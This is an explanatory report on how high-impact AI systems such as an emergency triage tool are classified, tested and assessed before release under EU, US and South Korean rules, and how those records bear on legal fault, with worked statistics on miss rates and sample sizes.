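# Testing and conformity assessment of high-impact AI systems before release, and what they show about fault

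## What is tested and assessed before release, and the degrees of fault

A high-impact AI system is one whose errors can seriously affect people's safety, their rights or their access to essential services. Software that scores loan applicants is an example, and so is software that decides which patient a doctor sees first. Laws in the European Union, South Korea and the United States, among other places, require companies and public bodies to test and assess some of these systems before anyone sells or uses them. (South Korean law and US federal policy use the term "high-impact"; the EU has its own list of covered systems and calls them "high-risk".)

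Testing and assessment produce records such as test plans, results, decisions about which risks to accept, and signatures. If the system later hurts someone, courts and regulators can use those records to work out whether the company did everything it reasonably could, was careless, or knew about the problem and went ahead. The main AI statutes do not map assessment results to degrees of fault, so the connection has to come from reading the rules on assessment alongside the rules on fault.

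Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, the provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its professional activity.

### A triage tool in an emergency department

A fictional provider sells hospitals a tool for ranking the patients in an emergency department. A nurse at the front desk types in each arrival's age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and temperature, plus a few lines of free text. The tool combines this with the hospital's records of earlier visits, estimates how likely the patient is to need critical care, and orders the waiting list by that estimate. The deployer is a mid-sized public hospital with an overcrowded waiting room. Its nurses can move any patient up or down the list, but on a busy night they have little time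 to question the tool's ranking.

Suppose a woman of 58 comes in with nausea and an aching jaw. She is having a heart attack, but her pulse and blood pressure look normal, and the tool puts her near the bottom. She waits three hours, and by the time a doctor sees her, part of her heart muscle has died.

Undertriage means giving a patient too low an urgency. The opposite error, overtriage, also does harm, because a patient who is moved up needlessly takes a bed and a doctor away from someone else. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of real triage technology and modelled the trade-off. Under their assumptions, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These are projections that nobody has yet observed in a working hospital.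 They also warn that a model can separate sicker from less sick patients well on average without being ready for clinical use.

Triage without AI also goes wrong. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites mis-triage rates between 14.5% and 33%, despite validated triage scales. So one heart attack missed by an AI system is weak evidence that its provider did its job badly. However, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* cites a study with an 8.9% undertriage rate as a reason not to deploy early, since even a moderately inaccurate system could delay care for critically ill people. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, along with credit scoring, recruitment software and several police uses.

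### Testing, verification, validation and impact assessment

People use the terms "evaluation", "verification", "validation" and "testing" loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) proposes using evaluation as the umbrella term. Verification and validation are two goals an evaluation can have, and testing is one of many methods for reaching them.

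A test follows a specified, repeatable procedure and measures a defined characteristic. For example, the provider might run the triage tool on a fixed set of past patient records and count how often it gives a low rank to patients who ended up in intensive care. Interviewing nurses about the tool is also evaluation, but it isn't testing in this sense.

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it does what its intended users need in the conditions where they will use it. The tool's specification might require a ranking within two seconds and an alert for every patient whose blood pressure falls below a set value. The tool could meet both requirements and still fail the woman with the aching jaw, because the specification doesn't cover cases like hers. Only validation against the patients who actually come in would be likely to expose the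 gap.

Validation is also harder for a provider to do away from the setting where the system is used. NIST observes that a model's developer knows the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. This matters for fault as well as engineering, because the provider may know that the tool is weak on vague symptoms, and the hospital may know that many of its patients describe their symptoms vaguely, without either knowing both.

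In machine learning, and in the EU AI Act, "validation data" means data that developers use to evaluate and tune a system while they are still building it. "Testing data" is used for an independent check of the system before release. A developer's log of good validation results may therefore contain only tuning scores, and a lawyer who takes it as proof that the tool works in hospitals has misread it. The definitions are also still changing. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which went out for public comment in August 2026, lists the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification first among its open questions.

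An impact assessment starts by identifying who the tool could hurt, how badly, and what they could do about it. EU law makes deployers do part of this work. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the AI Act, public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system, and so must deployers that use one to judge creditworthiness or price insurance. The public hospital would probably have to write such an assessment. One obvious subject is whether the tool serves patients equally well whatever their sex or first language, since Ashour and colleagues cite studies in which urgency ratings differed by both.

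### Conformity assessment, and who carries it out

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that something meets specified requirements, and notes that the outcome can be negative. For a high-risk AI system in the EU, the AI Act sets those requirements. Test results supply part of the proof, and documents and the way the company works supply the rest. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, explains that this is because nobody can test software exhaustively. Assessors of medical software have therefore long wanted to see how a manufacturer develops its product and watches it after sale, as well as the product itself.

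How much weight an assessment deserves depends partly on who did it. ISO/IEC distinguish three positions:

- The provider can assess its own system, which makes it a first-party assessment. Hiring a consultant does not change that, so long as the consultant acts for the provider and under its control.
- The customer can do it, as a second party. The hospital's own trial of the triage tool before purchase would count, and so would a trial by a purchasing agency on behalf of several hospitals.
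- An independent body with no user interest in the system can do it, as a third party.

A statement that an AI system meets the requirements is called a declaration when the provider issues it and a certification when an independent body does. There is no term for such a statement from a customer. An accreditation body confirms that independent bodies are competent. A notified body is an independent assessor that an EU member state has designated for assessments under EU law.

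Government approval requires a public authority to examine the evidence and decide whether a product may go on sale. Under the EU AI Act, a provider uses the CE marking to indicate that its system meets the requirements. The marking does not mean that a public authority has approved the system, and some assessment procedures do not require an outside assessor to examine it.

### Where the approach comes from

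The AI Act takes its CE marking from European product-safety law. In 2008 the EU adopted a common framework for goods such as machinery and toys, with assessment procedures ranging from the manufacturer checking its own production to a notified body examining every item. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) describe how the European Commission built the AI Act on this framework, largely so that a machine or medical device containing AI would not need two separate assessments. They also report a standing criticism of the model, that the private assessment bodies have contracts with the companies they assess.

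The other source of pre-release assessment is US regulation of drugs and medical devices. Since 1938, US drug makers have had to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug. Congress added proof of effectiveness in 1962 and extended review before sale to many medical devices in 1976. Under this system, a public agency reviews the evidence and decides whether the product can be sold.

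### Four degrees of fault

A driver's brakes fail and the car hits a pedestrian. How much blame the driver deserves depends on what happened earlier.

- Honest error is harm that occurred although the person took reasonable care; in most legal systems it is a description and not a category of its own. The driver had the car serviced on schedule, and a brake hose with a hidden flaw burst.
- Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. The driver had skipped three years of services and had no idea that the brake pads were worn out.
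- Recklessness is going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk, which some legal systems treat as gross negligence and others as a form of intent. The brake warning light had been on for a week and the pedal felt soft, but the driver was late and took the hill road anyway.
- Wilful misconduct is a deliberate wrong, or a deliberate breach of duty by someone who knows that harm is likely. A mechanic had told the driver that the brakes were about to give out, and he forged the inspection certificate and went on carrying paying passengers.

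The crash can look identical in all four versions, so an investigator would learn more about fault from the service history and the mechanic's invoice than from the skid marks.

All of this concerns fault-based liability, which Werro and Büyüksagis (2015), in *The bounds between negligence and strict liability*, trace to a failure to act with proper care. Strict liability does not depend on fault. If the manufacturer of the brake hose is strictly liable for defects, the pedestrian has to show that the hose was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that its inspectors were careful.

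Strict liability is usually an exception that requires a specific rule. *Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR) Book VI* (Brüggemeier, 2011) reproduces a model European code under which people must make good the damage they cause intentionally or negligently, and are otherwise accountable only where a listed rule provides for it. Oertel (2024) sets out three grounds of liability in another set of model rules, the Principles of European Tort Law: faulty conduct, an abnormally dangerous activity, and damage done by one's helpers in the course of their work. The third ground is relevant to companies because their employees make the testing and release decisions.

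### How an assessment bears on fault

Assessors check whether a system meets certain requirements, usually before anyone has been harmed. They do not assign blame, and ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee. An assessment is still relevant to fault in two ways.

A recognised assessment procedure is a fair guide to what a reasonable company would have done, which is the standard of care in negligence, but it is not conclusive. Under Hong Kong law, for instance, breaking a relevant rule does not automatically make someone negligent but may count as initial evidence of negligence, according to CLIC's *Standard of care*, a public guide to the law there. For AI, the guide to good practice is also incomplete at present. When the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, its legislators acknowledged in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* that both the technical standards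 and the national assessment frameworks were late. Until those exist, it is harder to say exactly what a careful provider does.

An assessment also creates evidence of who knew what, and when. That knowledge can raise the standard of care. CLIC gives the example of someone who knows that an employee has only one good eye. The court then considers what a reasonable person with that knowledge would have done. By the same reasoning, if a provider's testers have reported that the triage tool ranks certain heart attacks too low, the provider can't defend itself by arguing that most companies would never have noticed.

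The case of the woman in the waiting room looks like honest error if the provider tested the tool on plenty of patients with unusual symptoms, found it reliable and told the hospital about the remaining misses. It looks like negligence if the test set contained no such patients and any emergency doctor would have suggested including them. If a tester reported the weakness three weeks before release, and the head of product read the report but shipped on schedule, hoping no harm would follow, that points towards recklessness. If someone deleted the bad results from the file that went to the hospital, the likely charge is wilful misconduct. The hospital's own records matter too, because nurses may have been complaining about the rankings for months without anyone telling the provider.

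NIST cautions that evaluations of AI systems often yield probabilities rather than certainties, so an honest test record for a triage tool will nearly always show that somebody knew it would miss some emergencies. That knowledge alone can't amount to recklessness, or releasing any such tool would be reckless. The argument has to be about whether the risk was justified, which depends on how likely and how serious the misses were, what the provider could have done to reduce them, and how the tool compared with a tired nurse working alone.

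## Deciding whether a system must be assessed

Before anyone plans a test, someone has to decide whether the rules cover the system. In the EU, US federal agencies and South Korea, the organisation that makes or uses the system decides this itself, often without consulting anyone. If it decides wrongly, a tool that needed an assessment can reach patients without one. The reasons it recorded at the time, or its failure to record any, then become evidence of how that happened.

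### The European Union

A provider can work through Article 6 of the AI Act as a series of questions. (The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act.)

1. Is the software an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or similar outputs?
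2. What does the provider intend it for?
3. Does one of the product-safety laws in Annex I cover it, and does that law require an outside assessor?
4. Does Annex III list the intended use?
5. If Annex III lists the use, does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply?

The triage tool predicts who will need critical care, so it is an AI system. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation together determine its intended purpose. The most detailed guide to this is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which was released for consultation in May 2026 and is not binding. In the Commission's view, a provider can't rely on a clause in its terms of service that excludes high-risk uses if its marketing promotes them. So a brochure showing nurses using the tool to sort patients in a crowded waiting room would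 count for more than a contract that calls it a "general scheduling aid".

Annex I covers products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under the product rules if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if the relevant law requires a third party to assess the product.

The European Union amended the definition of "safety component" in July 2026 because the old wording risked covering too many systems. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them, whatever its purpose. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar ends are excluded unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission gives the example of AI that tunes a household gas appliance to burn less fuel. This AI is a safety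 component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, even though saving fuel isn't a safety function. AI that only learns when the family wants the heating on is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a large bill. The Commission counts false negatives as malfunctions, so software can malfunction even when it runs exactly as its programmers wrote it.

The European Commission separates triage tools that are medical devices from those that are not. A triage tool that is a medical device and needs an outside assessor is high-risk under the product rules. According to MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, this category includes devices of class IIa and above, but not most class I devices or those a hospital makes for its own use. A triage tool that isn't a medical device is high-risk because Annex III lists emergency patient triage.

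The fictional tool estimates a patient's need for critical care from symptoms and vital signs. That looks like clinical assessment, so the tool is probably a medical device, but it is high-risk whether or not it is one. Even a triage tool in the lowest device class, which usually needs no outside assessor, is high-risk, because the Commission's draft applies Annex III to emergency triage systems wherever the product rules don't apply.

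The July 2026 amendment postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The triage tool's provider therefore has eight more months to comply if the tool is classed as a medical device that needs an outside assessor.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hospital could therefore buy a triage tool in 2029 that nobody has assessed under the AI Act, even if nobody misclassified it.

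### The exemption for listed uses

Some systems fall within Annex III but have little effect on the decisions it is concerned with. A provider can treat such a system as not high-risk if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents into fixed folders or spotting duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by tidying the wording of a report.
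- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A tool that finds oddities in a teacher's past grading is an example.
- It does preparatory work for a later assessment, such as indexing or translating the papers.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A provider can't obtain the exemption by arguing generally that its system is low-risk, or just by requiring a human to approve each output. It also can't obtain the exemption by splitting a tool into modules that look harmless separately but together influence decisions about individuals.

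The exemption is never available for a listed system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person such as health, behaviour or reliability. Grouping patients by age isn't necessarily profiling. Predicting how ill each of them is would be, so the triage tool could not use the exemption even if it were not a medical device. (The exemption doesn't apply to systems caught by the product rules at all.)

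A provider that claims the exemption must write its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database. The Commission expects the assessment to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the use falls within Annex III, which exemption condition applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. National authorities can ask for the assessment, but they don't approve it in advance. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy a system.

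### US federal agencies

US federal policy on high-impact AI covers only the government's own use. It would apply to a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, but not to a private hospital that bought the triage tool. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), officially numbered M-25-21, sets the current rules. Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

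AI is high-impact under the memorandum when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of several interests, including civil rights, access to credit or housing, access to critical government services, and human health and safety. The memorandum doesn't define how much weight makes something a principal basis, but the phrase seems narrower than the EU's concern with systems that materially influence a decision. If a nurse reads the tool's ranking, questions the patient at length and then decides, the tool has very likely influenced the decision, but an agency could argue that the nurse's questions were the principal basis. The nurse's involvement wouldn't be enough to win that argument, since AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

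Vought also lists fifteen categories in which AI is presumed high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for an agency's decision or action. They include the safety-critical parts of infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. Another includes patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, and the triage tool clearly falls within it.

To take a use out of a presumed category, an agency official must send the agency's chief AI officer a written determination that the use doesn't meet the definition. The chief AI officer must give OMB the determination on request and can reopen the question at any time. The agency must also publish a summary with its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

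If the use stays high-impact, the agency must meet minimum requirements, including testing before deployment, or stop using the AI. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the requirements if the chief AI officer certifies them and the agency meets certain other conditions, such as letting people opt out where possible.

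### South Korea

Under Article 2 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, an AI system is high-impact if it can significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights and is used in a listed field. The fields include energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan decisions, public services and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add others by decree. An emergency triage tool is used in healthcare and can endanger life, so it is almost certainly high-impact.

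Article 33 requires a business to review in advance whether its AI is high-impact. A business that is unsure can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the system's status, and the minister can consult a committee of experts before answering. Article 6 of the EU Act has no equivalent procedure, although EU providers can send questions to the Commission's AI Act Service Desk and national authorities.

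If a Korean company described its product accurately and the ministry replied that it was not high-impact, the company would have good evidence that it took care over the classification. But if the company had told the ministry that its triage tool was for arranging appointments, the request would be evidence against it.

### When a new purpose or design changes the answer

Small changes to the tool can change whether the rules cover it. The EU answers below follow examples from the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page on how to classify such systems, and from the draft guidelines. The US and Korean answers apply the general definitions and are less certain.

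| Version of the tool | EU | US federal hospital | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks arrivals by estimated need for critical care | High-risk | Presumed high-impact | Almost certainly high-impact |
| Shows the nurse's readings in a standard layout, with no score or ranking | Probably exempt | Probably not high-impact | Probably not high-impact |
| Estimates recovery times so that managers can plan beds | Not a listed use | Probably not high-impact | Unclear: healthcare is a listed field, but the effect on safety is indirect |
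| Same estimates, but nurses now use them to decide who is seen first | High-risk | Presumed high-impact if the estimates are a principal basis | Probably high-impact |

In the last row, the hospital may not have changed the software. A manager could have noticed that the patients with the longest estimated recovery times tended to be the sickest and told the front desk to sort by that column. Under Article 25 of the EU Act, a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's obligations. The hospital would then have to show that the estimates work for triage, a use nobody had tested.

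Since the July 2026 amendment, the original provider must help in that situation by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If a patient then came to harm, the manual's exclusion of triage would support the provider's case and weaken the hospital's.

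M-25-21 uses the related concept of a "significant modification", which is a change to the software, or to the setting in which people use it, that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Agencies must plan to reassess a system after such a change.

### What US agencies did at the deadline

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact AI uses into line with M-25-21 or stop them. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their published inventories of AI uses.

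The Department of Veterans Affairs had by far the most to report. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, such as helping to review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, so the requirements no longer applied to them.

Other agencies reported few or no high-impact uses. The Department of Labor listed one, a tool for removing personal information, and told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring protocols were still in progress and nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department had retired one use and gave no information about an appeal process for its other two. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small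 Business Administration identified no high-impact uses. The General Services Administration said it hadn't had to terminate anything, but it didn't sort uses by risk in its inventory.

The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact, and didn't respond to questions. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Its one remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements.

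Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had classed the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse because the deadline was known well in advance. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

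The inventories don't show whether the reclassifications were evasion. Staff mostly use an office assistant to draft emails and summarise documents, so Energy may have corrected an overcautious label. Or someone may have changed the label because the deadline was close and the testing wasn't done. To tell which, an investigator would need the written reasons, evidence of what staff used the tools for, and any test results that existed when the label changed. The four Veterans Affairs withdrawals are just as ambiguous, since M-25-21 requires agencies to stop non-compliant uses. The 90 sets of completed fields are the department's own account of its work, so they don't show that the tests were any good.

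### Honest misclassification and evasion

Suppose an EU provider sells hospitals a program that estimates how long each arriving patient will stay and marks the longest stays in red on the nurses' screen. In a self-assessment written before release, the provider describes the red marks, argues that they are only preparatory because a nurse decides who goes first, and concludes that the program does no profiling because it uses only age, complaint and vital signs. The provider registers the system on that basis.

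The conclusion is wrong because the program uses personal data to predict something about each patient's health, and nurses will naturally treat red as urgent. But this looks roughly like an honest error of classification, since the file describes the product the provider actually sold and an official could find the mistake by reading it.

Now suppose the file describes the same program as a bed-planning tool and leaves out the red marks, while the sales team shows nurses how to use them to decide who goes first. In an email, the head of product writes that the word "triage" would set the company back a year. The classification is no more wrong than before, but the provider has described a different product from the one it was selling, and the email is evidence of a motive.

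Carelessness falls in between. The provider may have copied the assessment from another product, or never looked at the Commission's examples, which list prioritising emergency-department patients as high-risk. The provider would struggle to defend such a mistake as a difficult question of interpretation.

According to the Commission, Article 80 of the AI Act lets a national authority examine any classification. If the classification is wrong, the authority can require the provider to comply and take corrective action, whatever the reason for the mistake. It can also impose penalties if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the requirements.

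Proving that purpose will usually mean comparing the self-assessment with sales presentations, contracts and earlier drafts, especially drafts that reached the opposite conclusion. A provider that relied on the exemption without a self-assessment has breached its duty to document, but the breach alone doesn't show whether it forgot to ask if the exemption applied or preferred not to know.

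## Designing the tests: measures, thresholds and sample sizes

Article 9(8) of the AI Act (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy) requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is whatever the provider measures, such as the share of emergencies that the triage tool ranks too low. A probabilistic threshold is the result the tool must achieve, with an allowance for chance, such as a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The Act doesn't set these numbers, so the provider has to choose them.

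A provider can plan the work in this order:

1. State the intended purpose and the exact claim the test should support.
2. Define the harmful error.
3. Choose the population, meaning the people the results should apply to.
4. Write down the measures and pass thresholds before anyone sees a result.
5. Work out how many cases the test needs, overall and for each group that matters.
6. Keep the test data away from the people who build and tune the system.
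7. Run the test on the version that will go on sale.
8. Report all the results, along with any cases left out and the reasons.

Measures, thresholds and sample sizes need to be set before testing because they are easy to adjust once the results are in. A provider that hoped for an error rate of 1% and got 1.3% can easily argue that 1.5% was acceptable all along. A dated plan lets a regulator check later whether anyone changed the threshold.

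### What counts as a missed emergency

The fictional provider wants to claim that its triage tool misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, with 95% confidence, both overall and among patients aged 80 or over. That claim means little until the provider defines "emergency" and "miss".

Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, studied 418,025 visits to a Boston emergency department between 2011 and 2019. Nurses there sorted patients on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Nguyen treated a visit as critical if the patient died in the hospital or reached intensive care within 24 hours. Among patients aged 18 to 64, nurses had put 14% of the critical cases in levels 3 to 5, and Nguyen counts all of these as undertriage. Only 12 of the 11,209 critical cases were in levels 4 and 5, so if level 3 had counted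 as urgent enough, the undertriage rate would have been about 0.1%. The nurses would therefore fail a 1% limit on undertriage under Nguyen's definition but meet it under the looser one.

Differing definitions may also explain some of the spread in published results for AI. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and notes that the study with the lowest rate used a stricter definition of undertriage, limited to harm.

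The fictional provider counts a patient as an emergency if they died in hospital, went to intensive care within 24 hours, or needed an urgent procedure such as reopening a blocked heart artery. It includes urgent procedures because of patients like the 58-year-old woman with the aching jaw. If she had gone to an ordinary heart ward, a definition covering only deaths and intensive care would have recorded her low ranking as correct. A miss is an emergency patient whose score falls below a fixed cut-off. The provider uses the score rather than the patient's place on the list because that place depends on who else is waiting.

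A provider also has to choose the denominator for the miss rate. In the Boston data, 6.1% of visits were critical, so a provider would need about 49,000 visits to collect 3,000 emergencies. If the tool missed 12 of them, its miss rate would be 0.4% of emergencies but only 0.02% of visits. The provider could then truthfully report that 99.98% of visits passed without a missed emergency, but a tool that missed every emergency would still score about 94% on the same measure.

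Finally, the plan needs a limit on false alarms. A tool that gives everyone a high score never misses an emergency, and it's useless.

### Which patients to test on

Article 10 of the AI Act requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data's statistical properties must suit the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and the data must reflect the particular setting of that use. Providers must also identify gaps in their data and work out how to fill them.

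The oldest patients are worth testing separately because they often arrive with muted vital signs and vague complaints, and Nguyen found that the severity index ranks them less well. Nguyen used the C statistic, which is the chance that, given a random patient who turned out to be critical and another who didn't, the scale had put the critical one in a more urgent level, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scale scores 1. The index scored 0.818 for patients aged 18 to 64 and 0.754 for those aged 80 or over.

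Nurses missed a smaller share of the critical cases among the oldest patients (11.1%, against 14.0% in the younger group). They had put more than half of all patients aged 80 or over in the two most urgent levels, so they caught more emergencies but also raised more false alarms. Because the oldest patients are critically ill more often, nurses still missed more emergencies per 100 visits in that group (1.42, against 0.55). Whether older patients fare worse depends on the measure, which is another reason to choose it first.

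The fictional provider's test set contains 3,000 emergencies, of which 150 (5%) involve patients aged 80 or over. In Boston the share was about 25%, so 3,000 emergencies from a similar hospital would have included roughly 750 such patients. Anyone reading the test plan could ask about this difference before seeing any results.

The explanation might be innocent, such as records that came from a town with a young population, or it might be careless data cleaning. Heart rate was missing from 2.5% of all visits in Nguyen's data but from 18.3% of the critical ones, so a developer who deleted incomplete records would lose nearly a fifth of the critical visits.

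### The emergency-department test

| Group | Emergencies | Missed | Observed miss rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) | Below 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3,000 | 12 | 0.4% | about 0.65% | Yes |
| Aged 80 or over | 150 | 3 | 2% | about 5% | Not shown |

The upper bound allows for the chance that the tool did well in the test by luck. If its true miss rate were 0.65%, it would miss 12 or fewer of 3,000 emergencies only about one time in twenty, and less often if the rate were higher. The provider can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the overall miss rate is below 0.65%, which meets the requirement.

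For the oldest patients the requirement isn't met. The true miss rate could be as high as 5%, but it could also be below 1%, because a tool that missed exactly 1% of emergencies would produce three or more misses in 150 cases about 19% of the time. The test therefore gives the provider no basis for claiming that the tool is good enough for these patients, and some reason to worry, but it doesn't prove that the tool is worse for them.

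The small number of older patients also makes the overall result look better. The tool missed 9 of 2,850 emergencies among younger patients, or about 0.3%. If the test set had contained 750 older patients, as in Boston, and the miss rates had stayed the same, the tool would have missed about 22 of 3,000 emergencies. The upper bound would have been slightly above 1%, and the tool would have failed overall as well.

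The provider could collect more emergency cases among older patients, lower the cut-off for that age group, or restrict the intended purpose to younger adults. If it changes the tool, it needs new cases for the next test, because it has used the current ones to improve the product. If it ignores the result and sells the tool for all ages, the failed test stays on file and affects its degree of fault.

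### The rule of three

Even a perfect score on 150 cases could not have supported the claim, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose the tool's true miss rate is p. The chance that it gets one emergency right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n independent emergencies right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound after a clean run is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

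Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if nothing went wrong in n cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons as a good approximation for more than 30 cases, crediting the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. The upper limit on the true risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation on the strength of one such series.

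For the 150 older patients, the rule gives 3/150, or 2%, which is double the limit even with no misses. A tool that misses exactly 1% of emergencies would miss none in 150 about 22% of the time.

Setting p to 0.01 in the exact equation gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the provider needs at least 299 emergencies, with no misses. The minimum rises to 473 with one miss, 628 with two and 773 with three.

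A provider that tests on only 299 emergencies will pass only if the tool misses none of them. If the tool's true miss rate among older patients were 0.4%, well within the requirement, it would still miss at least one of the 299 about 70% of the time and fail the test. To give such a tool roughly an 80% chance of passing, the provider needs about 1,200 emergencies in that age group. At the Boston rate of 12.7 critical cases per 100 visits by patients aged 80 or over, that means records of about 9,400 visits. This is a lot of data for a small company, though one large hospital could supply it (Nguyen's had 49,731 visits).

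The provider could have done this calculation in a few minutes before the test, and would then have known that 150 cases were too few.

Small groups can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a real difference. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, examined the health feature that OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026 and found no significant effect of race. But the data were compatible with an undertriage rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for white patients, which they say rules out firm conclusions. A company that reported only "no significant difference" would make its tool look fairer than the test had shown.

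### Repeats are not new cases

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent, which is easy to violate without noticing. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 short patient descriptions and varied each one in 16 ways, such as by changing the patient's race and sex, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, which is the 52% reported in their abstract.

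Those 64 responses came from four descriptions covering only two medical situations, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the system made no undertriage errors in 128 responses.

The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health handled one kind of asthma attack badly, but weak evidence about the share of all emergencies it would miss. The 128 passes in a row are limited in the same way. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate, but the passes came from repeated tests of only four cases.

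The triage tool's provider would make the same mistake if it took 30 real emergencies, changed the age and wording in each to produce 300, and claimed to have passed the minimum of 299. Such variations are useful for testing whether an irrelevant detail changes the answer, which bears on the robustness that Article 15 of the AI Act requires alongside accuracy. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks from family or friends playing down the symptoms, the recommendation in borderline cases changed 13.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. Since the fictional tool reads free text, its provider should test it with nurses' notes such as "husband thinks it's indigestion".

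### Failures too rare to count

Very rare failures require much larger samples. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Using the formula above, with miles in place of patients, we divide 3 by this rate and find that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

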